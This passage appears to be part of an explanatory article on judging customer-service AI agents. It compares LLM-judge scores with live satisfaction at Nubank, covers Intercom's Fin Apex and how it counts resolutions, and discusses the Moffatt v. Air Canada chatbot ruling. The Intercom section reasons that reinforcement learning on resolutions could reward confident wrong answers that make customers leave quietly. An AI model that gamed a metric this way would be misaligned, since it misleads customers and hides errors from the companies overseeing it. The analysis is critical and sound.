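Passing more hard cases to people can't explain the card-delivery result, because that would have lowered the self-service rate, which instead rose by 29 points. The weak starting point explains more, since the first version of the agent could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could track the card, look up the customer's data and order a replacement. A customer whose card is lost will be happier with an agent that can send a new one, however well either agent writes.

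### Do lower failure rates predict better results?

Nubank also compared evaluation scores with live results for eleven versions of the card-delivery agent, labelled V0 to V10. Before and during the rollout, it used LLM judges to measure how often each version failed the bank's criteria. Gupta and colleagues plotted the change in the average failure rate since V0 against the changes in tNPS and self-service rate.

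Versions with fewer failures did better with customers. V8 and V10 had failure rates about 20 to 25 points lower than V0's and the largest gains in tNPS, at 37 points. V6 barely improved on either measure. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong and conclude that teams can trust improvements in offline tests to carry over to customers.

Eleven versions are too few to support that conclusion. Even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.95, and that calculation treats the versions as independent, although each built on earlier ones. Several versions also gained new tools, and one change taught the agent to detect frustration and transfer the customer sooner. The ability to order a replacement card would both lower the failure rate and please customers. The correlation could therefore be high even if the evaluation could not distinguish between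 two similar versions, which is what a company usually needs it to do.

The move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is more informative because the two versions differed mainly in the underlying model. The GPT-5 version did better on everything but conciseness, and it also had better live results. Slightly longer replies apparently mattered less to these customers than the other improvements. But this is a single comparison, and Nubank had also adjusted the instructions for GPT-5.

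Nubank used the evaluation scores to decide which versions to launch, so versions that looked weak never reached customers. Leaving out low-scoring versions usually weakens a correlation, so the true relationship could be stronger than it appears in the plot. However, nobody can know whether customers would have liked some of the rejected versions, so the results support the evaluation's approvals better than its rejections.

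The relationship also varies between agents. For debt management, the failure rate fell by only 3.5 points while tNPS rose by 40. For credit limits, failures of empathy fell by 11 points and failures to use the customer's account details by 15, but tNPS rose by only 4.5. The agents had different criteria and different starting points, so these figures don't contradict the card-delivery result. But a company can't use the results for one product to predict how much halving failures would raise satisfaction with another.

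#### What this means for expert review

The experts' verdicts can be compared with the live results only indirectly, because the scores came from LLM judges that disagreed with the analysts in 11% to 27% of test cases. If the judges' mistakes were random, the analysts' verdicts would probably have predicted the live results better than the judges' scores did. The analysts' verdicts would have been worse predictors if the judges gave higher scores for qualities that customers also liked, such as a confident tone whether or not the reply was true.

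Nubank's data therefore suggest that its experts chose criteria that matter to customers, such as checking the delivery data before answering. They don't show that a reply that fails expert review is likely to lead to a complaint, because they compare whole versions, not individual conversations.

A company can test that link directly. Suppose experts at the invented shop judge 500 randomly chosen live replies without knowing what happened next. They pass 450 and fail 50. The shop then counts how many of these customers come back about the same issue within a month:

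| Invented example | Customers | Came back within a month |
|---|---|---|
| Experts passed the reply | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| Experts failed the reply | 50 | 15 (30%) |

The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the verdicts predict repeat contacts. Some of the 35 customers who received a failed reply and did not come back may have received Reply A and believed it, so these cases are not evidence that the experts were too strict. Someone would have to read the cases to learn why these customers did not come back, and why 45 others did after a reply that the experts had passed.

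### A fine-tuned model judged by its results

Intercom, a customer-service software company, relies much more on live results. In March 2026 it introduced Fin Apex 1.0, a fine-tuned model that writes the answers for its support agent, Fin. According to VentureBeat, Intercom trained an open-weight model, which it won't name, on its own support data, using reinforcement learning based on whether customers' issues were resolved.

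Intercom reports that Apex resolved 73.1% of issues, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 tied at 71.1%. It attributes Apex's lead to production tests over six months. The largest gain Intercom reports in *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) is for one gaming company, whose resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. The comparison between models is better evidence, because the gaming company's result is a before-and-after figure for a single customer.

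#### Why a two-point difference needs live traffic

In an A/B test, each customer sees only one model. With the same 5% risk of a false winner and 80% power as before, the number of conversations needed for each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two resolution rates. For 73.1% and 71.1%, n is about 7,900, so the test needs about 15,800 conversations in all. Fin handles more than two million conversations a week, so a test that included all of them would reach that total in about 80 minutes. A shop with 10,000 conversations a month would need about seven weeks.

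Experts would need far longer. They can judge both models' replies to the same message, which makes each judgement more informative. But to detect a two-point difference in how often replies are fit to send, they would still need about 2,350 pairs if their verdicts on the two models differed for 12% of messages, as in the invented comparison earlier. At ten minutes a pair, that is about 390 hours. Their verdicts would also measure something different, because whether a customer asks for more help depends only partly on whether the reply is right.

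Many improvements are smaller still. In an account from Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company, Fin's developers describe running dozens of A/B tests at once, each yielding a gain of only a fraction of a percentage point. Detecting a half-point improvement takes roughly 16 times as many conversations as detecting a two-point improvement.

#### What counts as a resolution

Intercom counts two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer indicates that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, for example by writing "That helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who simply leaves therefore counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and transfers the conversation. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution.

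Under this definition, all three replies in the invented refund case could count as resolutions. If the member believes Reply A and leaves, that is an assumed resolution. If she thanks the model for Reply C, that is a confirmed resolution, the more valuable kind. If she complains a week later in the same conversation, the resolution no longer counts, but the definition has no stated deduction for a customer who complains by phone.

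Intercom also has a financial interest in how resolutions are counted, because it charges $0.99 for each one. Its *Was that helpful?* (2025) acknowledges that classifying resolutions correctly directly affects its revenue. Intercom's customers have the opposite interest, since they pay for conversations wrongly counted as resolved.

Apex also learned from the same kind of result that Intercom uses to compare it with other models, which gives it an advantage like the one a model trained on past replies has on ROUGE. If customers who receive a confident wrong answer tend to leave quietly, training could make such answers more common and raise the resolution rate.

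Counting confirmed and assumed resolutions separately offers some protection. Suppose that 30 of every 100 conversations end in a confirmed resolution and 40 in an assumed one. If a new model raises the total from 70 to 73 but confirmed resolutions stay at 30, the whole gain comes from customers who left without replying. Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, expects the ratio of confirmed to assumed resolutions to stay roughly constant whenever the model changes, according to *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026). Checking this ratio would expose a model that makes people give up, but not one that makes false promises like Reply C's, which earns a confirmed resolution.

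#### Slower replies and fewer transfers

The resolution rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the content of a reply. When Intercom varied Fin's speed by amounts too small for customers to notice, slower replies led to more deflections (conversations that never reached a human agent) and more positive feedback, without lowering satisfaction scores. Reid suggested to Bronsdon that a longer wait may make customers think the bot has done more work. Intercom now accounts for speed when it compares models. Apex answers 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model, so the effect of speed would have reduced its lead.

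Transferring a customer to a human agent lowers a model's resolution rate, even when the transfer is correct. A customer with faulty headphones and a legal claim should reach a human agent, but a model that kept her in the chat would have a higher rate. In March 2026 Intercom changed what it charges for, so that a transfer its client had planned in advance also counts as a successful outcome, though the resolution rate still excludes such transfers. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that full automation is not always appropriate.

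#### Later versions

Intercom has since renamed itself Fin, after its agent (Roche, 2026, *Fin Launches Fin Voice 2 With 24.5% Higher Resolution Rates*). Fin reports that Apex 2.0 has 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (made-up claims) than Apex 1.0. Its product page does not give an overall resolution rate for the new version, so the 8.6% can't be compared with the earlier 73.1%.

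The percentages are probably relative, because Fin also advertises a resolution rate 2.8% higher than that of rival models, which matches the ratio of 73.1% to 71.1%, a difference of 2 percentage points. If Apex 1.0 had 30 confirmed resolutions in every 100 conversations, a relative increase of 8.6% would raise that to between 32 and 33.

Confirmed resolutions are a better measure than the overall rate because they require some sign that the customer was content. Reporting hallucinations separately, as Fin does, is also sensible. A customer can be pleased with a made-up answer, so a person or a program has to check the answer against the facts.

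### An error that satisfaction scores miss

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, concerns a real promise much like the one in Reply C. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt relied on this advice and booked flights at full price. According to Air Canada's own web page, which the chatbot linked to, the airline would not consider such requests after the trip.

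Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. After weeks of emails, an airline representative admitted on 8 February 2023, 89 days after the conversation, that the chatbot had used "misleading words". A year later, the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. The tribunal said a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether a static page or a chatbot provides it.

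The decision records no satisfaction rating, but a survey on 11 November would very likely have missed the error, because the answer was clear and seemed helpful, and Moffatt had no reason to doubt it. A count of repeat contacts over the following week might have included the application of 17 November, but this would have looked like a customer following the chatbot's instructions. An expert reviewer with the bereavement policy could have seen, before anyone booked a flight, that the answer contradicted it.

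Such errors would barely change the average score even if the surveys came later. If a model gave this kind of advice in one conversation out of 1,000, and every affected customer went from promoter to detractor, tNPS would fall by only 0.2 points, even though the company would owe money to some of those customers.

The airline did not disclose what kind of chatbot it used, so the case is not evidence about language models or fine-tuning. It is also a single tribunal decision. The case is relevant to support reviews because the harm came from a false statement of policy, which a company can check for before it harms a customer.

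### Which questions belong to experts and which to live tests

Experts should decide whatever depends on facts that the customer can't see, and live tests should decide whatever depends on how customers behave.

| Question | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the reply follow the policy? | Expert review |
| Can the company keep the promises in it? | Expert review |
| Should the model have passed the case to a person? | Expert review |
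| Do customers understand the reply and act on it? | Live test, with repeat contacts |
| Does a new model resolve 2% more issues? | Live test |
| Do drafts save human agents time? | Live test, with experts checking what agents sent |

Expert review should come before live testing, because even a small live test exposes real customers to the model. Nubank launched each new version to 1% of traffic. At that share, if a company has 100,000 conversations a month and its model makes critical errors in 1% of replies, about ten customers a month would be affected. Intercom tests new models on transcripts of real support conversations before it compares resolution rates and satisfaction live, according to OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025).

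During the live test, experts should review a random sample of conversations from both models. Otherwise, the company may reward a model for errors that customers haven't discovered yet. Suppose the invented shop replaces a model whose replies promise refunds within 24 hours with one whose replies correctly say 10 working days. Same-day satisfaction will probably fall, and the resolution rate may fall too, as some members ask why refunds take so long. The shop should still keep the accurate model and track repeat contacts over the following month, when fewer members should be writing to ask where their money is.
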